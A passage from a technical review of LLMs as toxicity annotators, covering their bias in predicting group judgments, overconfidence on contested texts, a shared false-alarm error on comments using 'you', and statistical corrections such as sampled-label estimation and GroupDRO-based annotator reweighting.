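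A single LLM estimate was also more accurate than a single person's prediction for all three gender groups. People tended to underestimate how many people would call a comment toxic. Averaging several people's predictions improved accuracy at first, but the gains then levelled off, as the formula implies when predictors share a bias or make correlated errors. People were worse at predicting the other gender's judgments, especially women predicting men's, while the LLM's accuracy changed little between groups.

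Asking the same LLM repeatedly and averaging its answers added little, because its answers hardly vary and most of its error is bias. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes an LLM's answers more random, didn't help much either. Averaging the answers of large LLMs from different developers brought modest gains, but the averages were often less accurate than the best single LLM. The choice of LLM mattered far more, and determined whether the LLM beat the human predictors.

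The later stages of training seem to cause some of this bias. The base version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained only to continue text, gave estimates for women with an average bias of under 1 point and a variance of 0.033. The version trained further to follow instructions had an average bias of about 10 points and a variance of about 0.001. The instruction-trained version was more accurate when each gave one estimate. Averaging many samples might favour the base version, although an average bias near zero can also result from large errors on individual comments cancelling out.

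### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Many LLMs can write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Amin and colleagues found that turning this on often made estimates worse, particularly for non-binary people. One comment contained the words "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B's reasoning stated that non-binary people are not men, so the comment was not aimed at them. The model predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did.

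Amin and colleagues use the term "criterion drift" for when an LLM starts by estimating how people would vote, but partway through its answer switches to checking whether the comment meets a definition of toxicity. In effect, it moves from the population reading to the one-truth reading.

Whether the drift does harm depends on the LLM's estimate without reasoning. Non-binary annotators called the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Qwen3 8B predicted 79% without reasoning, so its lower estimates with reasoning were an improvement. Qwen3 32B's estimate without reasoning was already slightly too low, at 61%, and reasoning lowered it further. Amin and colleagues read only a selection of the reasoning traces, so criterion drift is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

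### Narrow groups and differences between groups

DICES has no human predictors, but it has enough votes to test LLM estimates for narrower groups. All 16 LLMs became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. But several LLMs became more accurate when the target narrowed from young people to young men with no education beyond high school.

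Amin and colleagues attribute the first pattern to sparse training data about narrow groups. Sampling error could also contribute, since a share measured on few people is noisy and even a perfect prediction would appear to miss it. The same people judged every conversation in DICES-350, so one strict annotator can raise a small group's share in all of them.

A low error also doesn't prove that an LLM knows anything about a particular group. It could give everyone the same sensible estimate. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether predictors knew which comments two groups judge differently, by correlating the predicted difference between the groups with the actual one:

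| Predictor | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| People predicting their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Human predictors and LLMs did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the differences between women and men. Human predictors were significantly better than several LLMs, including the two in the table, at predicting the differences between men and non-binary people, and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning effort came close to them. Neither people nor LLMs could predict the differences between women and non-binary people, who largely agreed.

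The human advantage is based on little data. Each comment had only three or four predictions by non-binary people, and sampling error can shift the measured difference between men and non-binary people by about 15 points. The p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03 in a study that compared 19 LLMs with people, so one or two of these results might be due to chance. However, sampling error usually weakens a correlation, and the human predictors achieved theirs despite it.

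### Do LLMs know which comments divide people?

With a yes-or-no label, the share of people who would call a comment toxic also shows how divided they are. If 30% would call it toxic, 70% would not. Accurate estimates for every comment would therefore also show which comments are contested. But an LLM's average error can be low because it does well on the many comments that people agree about, even if its estimates for contested comments are poor. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLMs as judges, warns that LLM annotators tend to agree with each other more than people do, and that relying on them may hide real disagreement about hate speech.

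Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on five datasets, including hate speech from Gab. They asked each LLM what proportion of annotators would say yes, and separately asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. The stated proportion was closer to the annotators' actual proportion in more than 90% of comparisons, but counting was usually better at predicting the majority label. A project that samples an LLM repeatedly to get a more reliable hard label may therefore lose the information about disagreement.

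Even the stated proportions were only a rough guide. On a random sample of the Gab posts, the LLMs' predicted spread correlated with the actual spread at about 0.4 on average. The best LLM reached 0.46, while DeBERTa, a small language model that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares, reached 0.55.

They also picked out posts where the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. On these Gab posts, the best LLM's estimate of the human share was off by 17 points on average. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, so the LLM did no better than someone who knew only that the posts were contested. DeBERTa was off by 26 points, so training on human votes did not solve this problem.

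The results on reasoning fit those of Amin and colleagues. On contested posts, LLMs trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than comparable ordinary LLMs in 82% of comparisons. Yet asking an ordinary LLM to think step by step improved its estimates in 70% of comparisons. This suggests that the type of training, rather than reasoning itself, makes the estimates worse. When Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary model disagreed, the reasoning model usually treated all annotators as if they would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model accounted for their different backgrounds.

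### Overconfidence about contested tweets

In *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked twelve LLMs whether 10,753 tweets were offensive. Five trained annotators had labelled each tweet. The table compares GPT-4o, the most accurate of the twelve, with an annotator picked at random from each tweet's five.

| Human votes | Random annotator matches the majority | GPT-4o matches the majority |
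|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 94% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 60% |

On tweets that divided people, where the majority label depends on a single vote, GPT-4o matched the majority as often as a typical annotator did. Lu, Ma and colleagues nevertheless treat the drop from 94% to 60% as a weakness of the LLM.

The LLMs' overconfidence on tweets that divide people is the more serious problem. The researchers asked most of the LLMs about each tweet at five temperatures and used the share of "offensive" answers as the LLM's confidence that the tweet was offensive. Even when people had split 3 to 2, the LLMs mostly repeated the same answer. On these tweets, the average squared difference between GPT-4o's confidence and the human vote share was 0.19, whereas always answering 50% would have given 0.01. The LLMs also leaned towards "offensive". When three of five people had called a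 tweet inoffensive, the LLMs agreed with the majority only 46% of the time.

These LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and they were tested by counting repeated answers, which Ni and colleagues found to be worse at capturing disagreement. The same LLMs might have looked less overconfident if asked directly what share of people would give each answer.

### Training an LLM to match the votes

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this overconfidence through training. Their LLM gives a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. It first learns from tweets that each come with the majority label, the level of human agreement and an explanation by GPT-4o. Tweets that people agreed about count more towards learning the label, and contested ones count more towards learning the explanation. A second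 stage of training gives the LLM a higher reward the closer its confidence is to the human vote share and the better its explanation matches GPT-4o's.

They tested the method on a test set from the same collection of tweets, with these results for Qwen3 8B:

| Training | Accuracy | Average distance from vote share | Correlation with vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 27 points | 0.58 |
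| Majority labels | 82% | 20 points | 0.63 |
| Majority labels, explanations and confidence | 80% | 17 points | 0.67 |
| Full method | 84% | 16 points | 0.75 |

Training on majority labels alone brought the LLM's predictions closer to the votes, because it got more labels right. Learning from the level of agreement brought them closer still. The correlation rises both when an LLM chooses the right label and when it recognises contested tweets, so it does not show how much the LLM improved at the second task.

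The improvement also depended on having human votes for the same task. Training the LLM on votes about sarcasm lowered its correlation on the tweets from 0.58 to 0.53, although it also reduced the average distance from 27 to 23 points. Researchers who want an LLM to predict how people disagree about toxicity may still have to collect several human votes per text to train it.

### LLMs and crowd workers

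Asking several different LLMs may reveal more about disagreement among people than asking one LLM several times. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the same texts with the same instructions. They measured how divided the LLMs were using 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of LLMs that answered yes. This is 0 when all the LLMs agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, this measure averaged 0.08 for texts they labelled unanimously and 0.25 for texts they disagreed on. The results for the other seven tasks were similar.

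All the LLMs except the oldest agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. On the more reliable tasks, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among the researchers and between 0.47 and 0.64 for these LLMs. On the less reliable tasks, it was 0.28 among the researchers and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the LLMs.

They also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the LLMs did. This supports replacing individual crowd workers with LLMs, but none of the tasks concerned toxicity, and the researchers had no training in applying the instructions. GPT-5.5, one of the LLMs tested, had also helped to draft those instructions, which may have given the LLMs an advantage.

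Nakamura and colleagues tried more explicit instructions on only one task. Agreement among the researchers rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent LLMs improved too. Some of the disagreement that an LLM might be asked to predict therefore comes from vague instructions rather than lasting differences of opinion.

### Classifiers trained on human or LLM labels

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares human and LLM labels as training data for classifiers that detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowd workers labelled 3,800 training comments, one person per comment. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the same comments and about 21,000 more. Both LLMs gave their own verdicts and did not predict how a group would vote. The researchers trained four BERT-style language models on each set of labels and tested them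 on comments with three to six human labels each.

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost of labels | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | Ran locally | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Ran locally | 73.5 |

The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels beat the human labels for three of the four language models, at about a tenth of the cost. The human labels were at a disadvantage because only one annotator labeled each comment, on a task where alpha was below 0.5. Three votes per comment would have given better labels but cost three times as much.

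The ranking held when Hakimi and colleagues replaced the majority labels with soft labels, computed either with Dawid-Skene or by treating all annotators as equally reliable. GPT-5.2's larger set still scored higher with the same three language models, by 2 to 6 points with the Dawid-Skene labels and by 0.3 to 3 points with the equal-reliability labels. The advantage was smallest with these last labels, which stay closest to the vote share.

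The wording of the task also mattered. The crowd workers and the LLMs answered two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. The crowd confirmed 61% of the comments GPT-5.2 flagged this way, but only 49% of those it flagged when it decided in one step whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Classifiers trained on 3,800 of the one-step labels scored 2 to 5 points lower. Some shared errors remained even with the two questions, such as flagging too many comments about border control.

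An expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with individual crowd workers 85% of the time on average, but with Qwen3.5 only 76% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues found the reverse. Hakimi and colleagues kept only six of eight recruits after a qualifying test, and they asked two simple questions instead of using a political science codebook, so careful selection and a simpler task may explain the difference. In 26 of the 29 cases where the expert and Qwen3.5 disagreed, the LLM had flagged a comment the expert considered acceptable.

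Classifiers trained on LLM labels were also more confident when they were wrong. After training on human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% for the larger GPT-5.2 set and 21% to 39% for the larger Qwen3.5 set. These LLM sets were more than six times as large as the human set, so longer training may explain some of the difference. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would still miss more mistakes from the classifiers trained on LLM labels.

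## The error that LLM annotators share about the word "you"

Perspective is about to close. Jigsaw has stopped taking requests from new users and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers who relied on Perspective need a replacement, and an LLM is an obvious choice because it needs only a prompt. LLM labels often match people's labels about as well as another person's would, but an LLM that agrees well with people on average can still make a consistent error on one kind of text.

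In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance found this error by comparing seven LLM annotators with the crowd labels in Civil Comments. They rebuilt the reply threads, which gave them 1.25 million comments. For 7.6% of these, at least half of the crowd annotators had called the comment toxic. Two of the LLMs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same question as the crowd, with the same options and definitions. The other five were smaller open models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Granite and Llama families. Haiku and Qwen labelled every comment, and the rest labelled a sample of about 60,000.

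### More "you", more false alarms

Haiku labeled the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labeled it non-toxic when "they" replaced "you". The table shows how often different annotators flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. The count of "you" includes "your", "yourself" and contractions such as "you're".

| Annotator | Flagged, no "you" | Flagged, four or more |
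|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, a small toxicity classifier | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd annotator | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Detoxify's rate also triples, but from such a low level that it adds few false alarms.

Longer comments contain more "you"s and more chances to offend, but the pattern held within each of five bands of comment length. The crowd could also have missed some rudeness, so Yue and Vance looked only at comments that no one had voted "toxic" or marked for a specific fault such as an insult or a threat. Haiku's false-alarm rate still rose from 8.3% to 42.9%.

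### Changing only the pronouns

Comments that address someone may also contain more disagreement, so these figures alone do not show that the pronoun causes the error. To test this, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" and "your" to "their", then had the LLM label the original and edited comments in one shuffled batch. Because mechanical edits can produce odd sentences, they also had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, with instructions to preserve the tone. In a third test, they changed "they" to "you" in comments that had contained no "you".

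The table covers replies at least two levels down in a thread that fewer than 20% of crowd annotators had called toxic.

| Change | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they", fixed rule | 28.4% to 19.5% | 33.6% to 21.9% |
| "You" to third person, paraphrases | 26.7% to 18.1% | 34.4% to 22.2% |
| "They" to "you", fixed rule | 9.8% to 14.6% | 13.8% to 20.1% |

The pronoun affects the label in both directions, but it explains only part of the gap in the first table. In non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s, the edit lowered Haiku's flag rate by 12 points, compared with a 39-point gap between these comments and those without "you". The rest of the gap presumably comes from whatever tends to accompany direct address, such as arguing.

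No person judged the edited comments, which matters for some of them. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" but accepted the version with "they". No crowd annotator had called the original toxic, but it insults another participant, and the edit redirects the insult to someone else. Civil Comments defines toxicity by whether a comment would drive someone out of the discussion, so people might also find the edited version milder. This objection does not apply to the comment recommending an awesome article.

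### Why toxicity seems to rise with depth

A reply usually addresses the person it answers. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain "you", compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. An annotator that flags comments containing "you" too often will therefore flag deep replies too often. Yue and Vance fitted a straight line to the share of toxic comments at each depth. The share fell by 0.12 percentage points per level under the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 under Haiku's.

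Errors that are equally common at every depth could not have caused this. If an annotator catches a share TPR of the toxic comments and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, whatever their depth, then

reported slope = (TPR − FPR) × true slope

Haiku catches 65.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 18.8% of the rest. If those rates were the same at every depth, its slope would have been (0.651 − 0.188) × (−0.12), or about −0.06. False alarms that become more common with depth account for 90% of the difference between Haiku's slope and the crowd's. That difference shrank by two thirds when Yue and Vance edited every "you" in their sample, and it disappeared when they compared comments only with others in the same thread.

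The crowd had judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to, so they may have missed hostility that the context would reveal. For 9,903 of the replies, other researchers had collected labels from annotators who saw the earlier comment. Toxicity also fell with depth in those labels, by 0.13 points per level. Haiku was given the same context, but its toxicity ratings rose by 1.92 points per level.

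Better instructions did not help either. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic widened the gap between its slope and the crowd's from 1.24 points to 1.50. Letting it reason at length widened the gap to 2.07.

This error can change a study's conclusions. In 74 pairs of news sites, crowd labels clearly show which site has the larger share of toxic comments, but Haiku's labels reverse the order in 16 of them. Detoxify, which Yue and Vance used as a stand-in for Perspective, showed almost no change in toxicity deeper in a thread. A researcher who replaces Perspective with Haiku could therefore report that online discussions have become more hostile deeper in the thread, when only the measuring tool has changed.

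### The same tendency in all seven LLMs

Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, about three times as many as the crowd, so some of its false alarms reflect general strictness. For a fairer comparison, Yue and Vance limited each LLM's flags to the comments it scored highest, about as many as the crowd called toxic. Haiku and Sonnet rated toxicity from 0 to 100 for this test. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

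| LLM | Agreement with the crowd | False alarms, four or more "you"s relative to none | Slope minus the crowd's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 0.33 | 4.3 times | +0.49 |
| Haiku | 0.31 | 5.1 times | +0.39 |
| Llama | 0.30 | 5.0 times | +0.26 |
| Granite | 0.30 | 3.3 times | +0.18 |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 3.6 times | −0.07 |
| OLMo | 0.24 | 4.0 times | +0.23 |
| Qwen | 0.21 | 3.3 times | +0.19 |

All seven LLMs flagged "you" too often, although they came from six developers. The effect on the slope varied more. Gemma's slope was not clearly different from the crowd's, because its other errors pulled it down. The two Claude models were the only commercial LLMs in the test, so the results do not show how large the error is in OpenAI's or Google's commercial models.

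### The exception for chatbot dialogues

Chatbots often say "you" to their users, so this error could badly damage labels for LLM outputs, but Yue and Vance did not find it in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. This dataset contains 78,874 turns from conversations between crowd workers and chatbots, each labelled safe or unsafe by people. Haiku flagged safe turns with "you" as toxic 0.2 percentage points less often than safe turns without it, and Sonnet flagged them 0.4 points less often. On news comments, both models had flagged non-toxic comments with "you" about 17 points more often than those without it.

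Haiku did show the error on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages. Even when it answered each forum's own question, such as whether a post was hate speech, it flagged acceptable posts with "you" 3 to 8 points more often than acceptable posts without it. The dialogues were an exception, possibly because "you" is ordinary in a conversation between two parties. At every position in the dialogues, between 56% and 75% of the safe turns contained the word, so it was weak evidence of whether the speakers were arguing.

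The exception is less certain for turns with many "you"s. Haiku flagged safe turns with three or more "you"s 2.7 times as often as safe turns with none. Among turns that Detoxify scored as clearly harmless, the ratio was 1.5 (95% interval 0.3 to 3.0), which is compatible with no effect. Yue and Vance did not run the pronoun edits on these dialogues, so the cause of the higher rate is unknown. The data is also from 2021 and mixes people's turns with chatbots' turns. Today's chatbots tend to write longer replies, which have more room for "you".

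The study therefore shows that LLM annotators can share an error, but not that this error spoils labels for LLM outputs. On the dialogues, Haiku had a different problem. The rate at which people labelled turns unsafe rose by 1.02 points per turn, but Haiku's toxicity labels showed no rise. This is partly because asking whether a turn is toxic is different from asking whether it is unsafe. When Haiku judged whether each turn was acceptable, with the previous turn in view, its labels rose by 0.52 points per turn.

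### Why a high agreement score is not enough

Researchers usually check an LLM annotator by comparing its labels with a few hundred human labels and reporting an agreement score such as kappa. That score depends only on how many errors of each kind the LLM makes. If the LLM wrongly flags a harmless reply at the bottom of a thread instead of a harmless comment at the top, kappa stays the same, but toxicity appears to rise more steeply through the thread.

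Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. An LLM catches 80% of the toxic comments. It also wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. Its kappa is 0.58, which many researchers would accept, yet its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level when the true rate is constant. Yue and Vance also prove that, on the news comments, an LLM with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65.

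That is a worst case. Across all the LLMs and classifiers tested, higher agreement usually went with smaller errors in the slope, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a trend. An ordinary agreement check would also have given some warning here, since the LLMs' kappas were between 0.10 and 0.33, while a single crowd annotator reached 0.43. But agreement was a poor guide for choosing among the LLMs, because the two that agreed best with the crowd, Sonnet and Haiku, distorted the slope most. It was also a poor guide for choosing among prompts. Adding eight labelled examples raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the error in its slope.

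Worst-group accuracy would reveal the error, but only if researchers thought to group comments by how often they use "you". Haiku correctly labels 88% of the non-toxic comments without "you" and 49% of those with four or more uses of the word. A classifier trained on these labels could learn a spurious correlation between "you" and toxicity. Yue and Vance did not train a classifier, so we don't know how strongly it would learn this correlation.

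### What pooling does to a shared error

Averaging votes from several LLMs does not reduce this error in the soft label, because all the LLMs share it. Suppose seven LLMs each flag 5% of harmless comments without "you" and 20% of harmless comments that use "you" many times. The average vote share will be 0.05 for the first kind and 0.20 for the second.

A majority vote might make fewer errors. If the seven LLMs err independently on harmless comments with many "you"s, at least four will flag the same comment only 3% of the time. If they all wrongly flag the same comments, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time. Yue and Vance tested the LLMs separately, so their results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

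Errors that depend on each other can do worse than survive pooling. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that they can reverse the best label, even for a method that knows every annotator's error rates exactly. In their example, half of the texts belong to each class. Annotators 1 and 3 share training data and usually vote alike, while annotator 2 tends to vote against them. With "toxic" as one of the classes, the votes on one text are:

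| Annotator | Vote | Probability of this vote if toxic | Probability of this vote if not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not toxic | 0.72 | 0.085 |
| 2 | Toxic | 0.38 | 0.028 |
| 3 | Toxic | 0.25 | 0.98 |

A method that assumes independence, as Dawid-Skene does, multiplies the numbers in each column. It gets 0.070 for "toxic" and 0.0023 for "not toxic", so the probability of "toxic" is 0.968. But these three votes rarely occur together, because annotators 1 and 3 seldom disagree. They occur together on 0.019% of toxic texts and 0.48% of non-toxic ones, so the correct probability of "toxic" is 0.038.

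The example is contrived, because annotators 1 and 3 are wrong about most texts and this combination of votes would turn up on only about one text in 400. Balasubramanian and colleagues' second theorem is more worrying, because it applies even when every annotator is better than chance and the crowd is as large as you like. These invented numbers satisfy its conditions. On harmless texts, 30% of the LLMs vote "toxic". On four in five toxic texts, 90% do. On the remaining toxic texts, a shared blind spot leads 90% to vote "not toxic". A method that assumes independence treats that agreement as overwhelming evidence that the text is harmless. If half of all texts are toxic, the method misclassifies 10% of all texts, however many LLMs vote.

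A method that models the dependence can treat 90% agreement on "not toxic" as a sign of possible error, because harmless texts produce only 70% agreement. Such a method can therefore beat an ordinary weighted vote, as it did on Jigsaw's comments. It works only when the shared error leaves a distinctive pattern in the votes. If the LLMs vote the same way on a harmless comment full of "you"s as on a toxic one, no rule based only on the votes can tell the two apart.

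A rule that also uses the text has a better chance. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs judged whether passages in financial statements met accounting rules. On 8,837 cases where the LLMs disagreed and people supplied the correct label, the majority vote had an F1 of 67.1, below the best single LLM's 71.3. A classifier trained on the human labels, using both the text and the LLMs' probabilities, reached 81.7. But for the 11,161 cases where the LLMs agreed, the dataset keeps the label they agreed on. If the three LLMs share an error, many of the affected cases will be among these, and human review of disagreements will miss them.

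### Correcting the total with a random sample

Finding an error that LLMs share requires human labels on texts chosen at random, including texts on which the LLMs agree. Suppose an LLM flags 220 of 1,000 chatbot replies, and people label a random 100 of the 1,000. In that sample, the LLM flagged 22 replies and people called 8 toxic, so the LLM's count was 14 too high. Scaled up to all 1,000 replies, its count is an estimated 140 too high, which gives a corrected total of 80 toxic replies.

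Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, builds on this idea but gives some comments a higher chance of selection than others. The general formula is

estimate = Σ b_i p_i + Σ b_i (z_i − p_i) / π_i

The first sum runs over all comments and the second over those that people labelled. Here p_i is the predicted probability that comment i is toxic, z_i is its human label (1 or 0), and π_i is its chance of entering the sample. The weight b_i is 1 when the goal is to count toxic comments. For the slope, it is largest for comments far from the average depth. Dividing by π_i corrects for the unequal chances of selection. A comment with a 10% chance enters one sample in ten on average, so its error counts ten times when it does. Over many possible samples, the second sum averages to the full error of the predictions, whatever mistakes the LLM makes.

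Threadsafe starts with a small set of human labels and fits a statistical model that predicts the human label from the LLM's answer, other classifiers' scores and the comment's place in the thread. It then picks more comments to label over four rounds, favouring those that strongly affect the slope and those whose label the model is unsure about. The estimate stays unbiased because each comment's chance of being picked is known, and a better model makes it more precise.

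Researchers often use a simpler correction, dividing an LLM's slope by TPR − FPR, calculated from its overall error rates. This would be right if the LLM's errors were equally common at every depth, but for Haiku it more than doubles the false rise, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

In simulated trials on datasets that people had fully labelled, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time. The typical margin of error for the slope on news comments was 1.34 points with 250 human labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are therefore usually enough to rule out Haiku's slope, which is 1.05 points above the crowd's. Even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

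The method corrects totals and trends but not the labels of individual texts. A developer could use it to estimate what share of a chatbot's replies people would call toxic, but a classifier trained on the LLM's labels would still learn from uncorrected labels.

The corrected total also depends on how the human labels are made. If each label is the majority vote of several people, the method estimates how many comments a majority would call toxic. If each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the method estimates the average share of annotators who would call a comment toxic, which is what matters on the population reading. Single annotators' labels vary more, and using them made the intervals in the trials about one and a half times as wide.

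## Learning how much weight each annotator's label gets

Cheng and colleagues use human-checked labels to correct the soft labels of individual texts while a classifier trains on them. Every training text has labels from six annotators, but only 1,000 texts have human-checked labels. The method weights the annotators' labels and keeps adjusting the weights so that the classifier does better on those 1,000 texts, especially on the kind of text where it does worst.

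### A network that weights the annotators

The method trains two language models together. The larger one, RoBERTa-large, is the toxicity classifier. The smaller one, RoBERTa-base, is the weight network. For each text it computes a score a_j for every annotator j, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

v_j = e^(a_j) / Σ e^(a_k)

The soft label for "toxic" is the total weight of the annotators who chose "toxic". Suppose the four annotators who called the dark web reply toxic get weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the two who disagreed get 0.10 and 0.05. The soft label is then 0.85, while the vote share is 0.67.

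Because the weights depend on the text, an annotator's label can get a large weight on malware and a small one on financial advice. Wawa and Dawid-Skene use one estimate of each annotator's reliability for the whole dataset. The weight network takes the text as input but not the votes, so it has to learn which annotators tend to be right about each kind of text.

Learning a weight for each annotator only works if the same annotators label the whole dataset, as the three people and three LLMs did here. In HateXplain, different people labelled different posts, so a weight for "the first annotator" would be a poor measure of anyone's reliability.

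### One objective inside another

Write θ for the classifier's parameters and w for the weight network's. The method looks for

the w that minimises R(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) is the θ that minimises L(θ; w)

L is the usual average cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs and the soft labels on the training texts. R is a loss on the clean texts. This setup is called bi-level optimisation because one minimisation problem sits inside another.

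The clean labels do not appear in L, so they affect the classifier only through the annotators' weights. Cheng and colleagues chose this design because 1,000 texts may be too few to train a robust classifier directly. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) supports this idea with an earlier method of the same type, which used clean images to weight training images that often had wrong labels. With only 15 clean images, its accuracy was about 2% lower than with larger clean sets, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Methods that trained directly on the clean images needed about 1,000 to match its accuracy.

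That result may not fully apply to Cheng and colleagues' method. Ren and colleagues calculated new weights for each batch of images without a weight network. Cheng and colleagues' weight network is a full language model, which could learn patterns in the 1,000 clean texts that do not hold for other texts.

### GroupDRO

For R, Cheng and colleagues use GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

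R(θ) = max over groups g of the average loss on group g

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) presents a practical way to train large networks with this objective. The algorithm gives each group a weight, multiplies it by e^(step size × loss) whenever a text from that group comes up, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, one update with a step size of 1 moves the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, so the classifier then learns more from the second group. An earlier algorithm switched to whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

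One of their tests resembles the problem of polite phrases in toxic replies. In a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nobody" often occur when the two sentences contradict each other, so a classifier can treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Ordinary training reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group. GroupDRO at first raised worst-group accuracy only to 66.4%, because the network fitted almost every training example and no group had a high training loss. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for GroupDRO and 66.0% for ordinary training. Giving rare groups more weight in advance did not work on this dataset.

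Cheng and colleagues define groups by a text's topic and correct label, so they can apply GroupDRO only to the clean texts. An algorithm sorted their data into 15 topics based on the texts' most common words. Among the responses, one topic's top words include "web", "dark", "safe" and "hacking", and another's include "sorry", "ai", "model" and "language". Toxic replies on the second topic would be a good test of whether a classifier treats an apology as a sign of harmlessness. When group information is missing, *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) has a second model estimate the probability that each text belongs to each group.

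With 15 topics and two labels, the responses form up to 30 groups, averaging about 33 clean texts each. The questions have 15 classes, so they form up to 225 groups, averaging four or five clean texts each. If the clean batches hold 16 texts, as the training batches do, and the 30 response groups are equally common, a batch will cover about 13 groups, and about ten of these will have only one reply. The "worst group" at a given step will then often be the single reply on which the classifier does worst. If that reply is mislabeled in the clean set, the error will have a large influence.

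A high loss also doesn't prove that a group suffers from a spurious correlation. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) applied GroupDRO to Civil Comments, with groups based on the identities that comments mention. A catch-all "background" group held 83% of the group weight even after the researchers cut the step size for these weights to a tenth.

Grouping by label can also make a classifier's probabilities miscalibrated, which matters for soft labels. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish between certain replies, 90% of which are toxic according to the clean labels. Average loss is lowest if it outputs 0.90 for all of them, which is calibrated. But the toxic and harmless replies are in different groups, and at an output of 0.90 the toxic group has a loss of 0.11 and the harmless group a loss of 2.30. The larger of the two losses is lowest at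 0.50, where both are 0.69. If these are the two worst groups, GroupDRO therefore pushes the output towards 0.50 whether the toxic share is 90% or 60%.

### Three updates

Finding the best classifier for every possible set of weights would take far too long, so Cheng and colleagues approximate it with a single training step. Each round of training has three updates:

1. Trial step: θ′ = θ − μ ∇_θ L(θ; w)
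2. Weight step: w_new = w − α ∇_w R(θ′)
3. Classifier step: θ_new = θ − μ ∇_θ L(θ; w_new)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, and μ and α are the step sizes. The trial step calculates what the classifier's parameters would be after an update on the current soft labels. The weight step calculates how a small change in the weights would have altered the clean loss after that update, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The classifier then returns to its previous parameters and takes its real step with the new soft labels. This procedure roughly doubles the training time.

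### When an annotator's weight rises

As with equal votes, the loss against a soft label is the weighted average of the losses against the individual labels. For one training text,

L = Σ v_j ℓ_j

where ℓ_j is the classifier's loss if annotator j's label were the only target. The trial step is therefore

θ′ = θ − μ Σ v_j ∇ℓ_j

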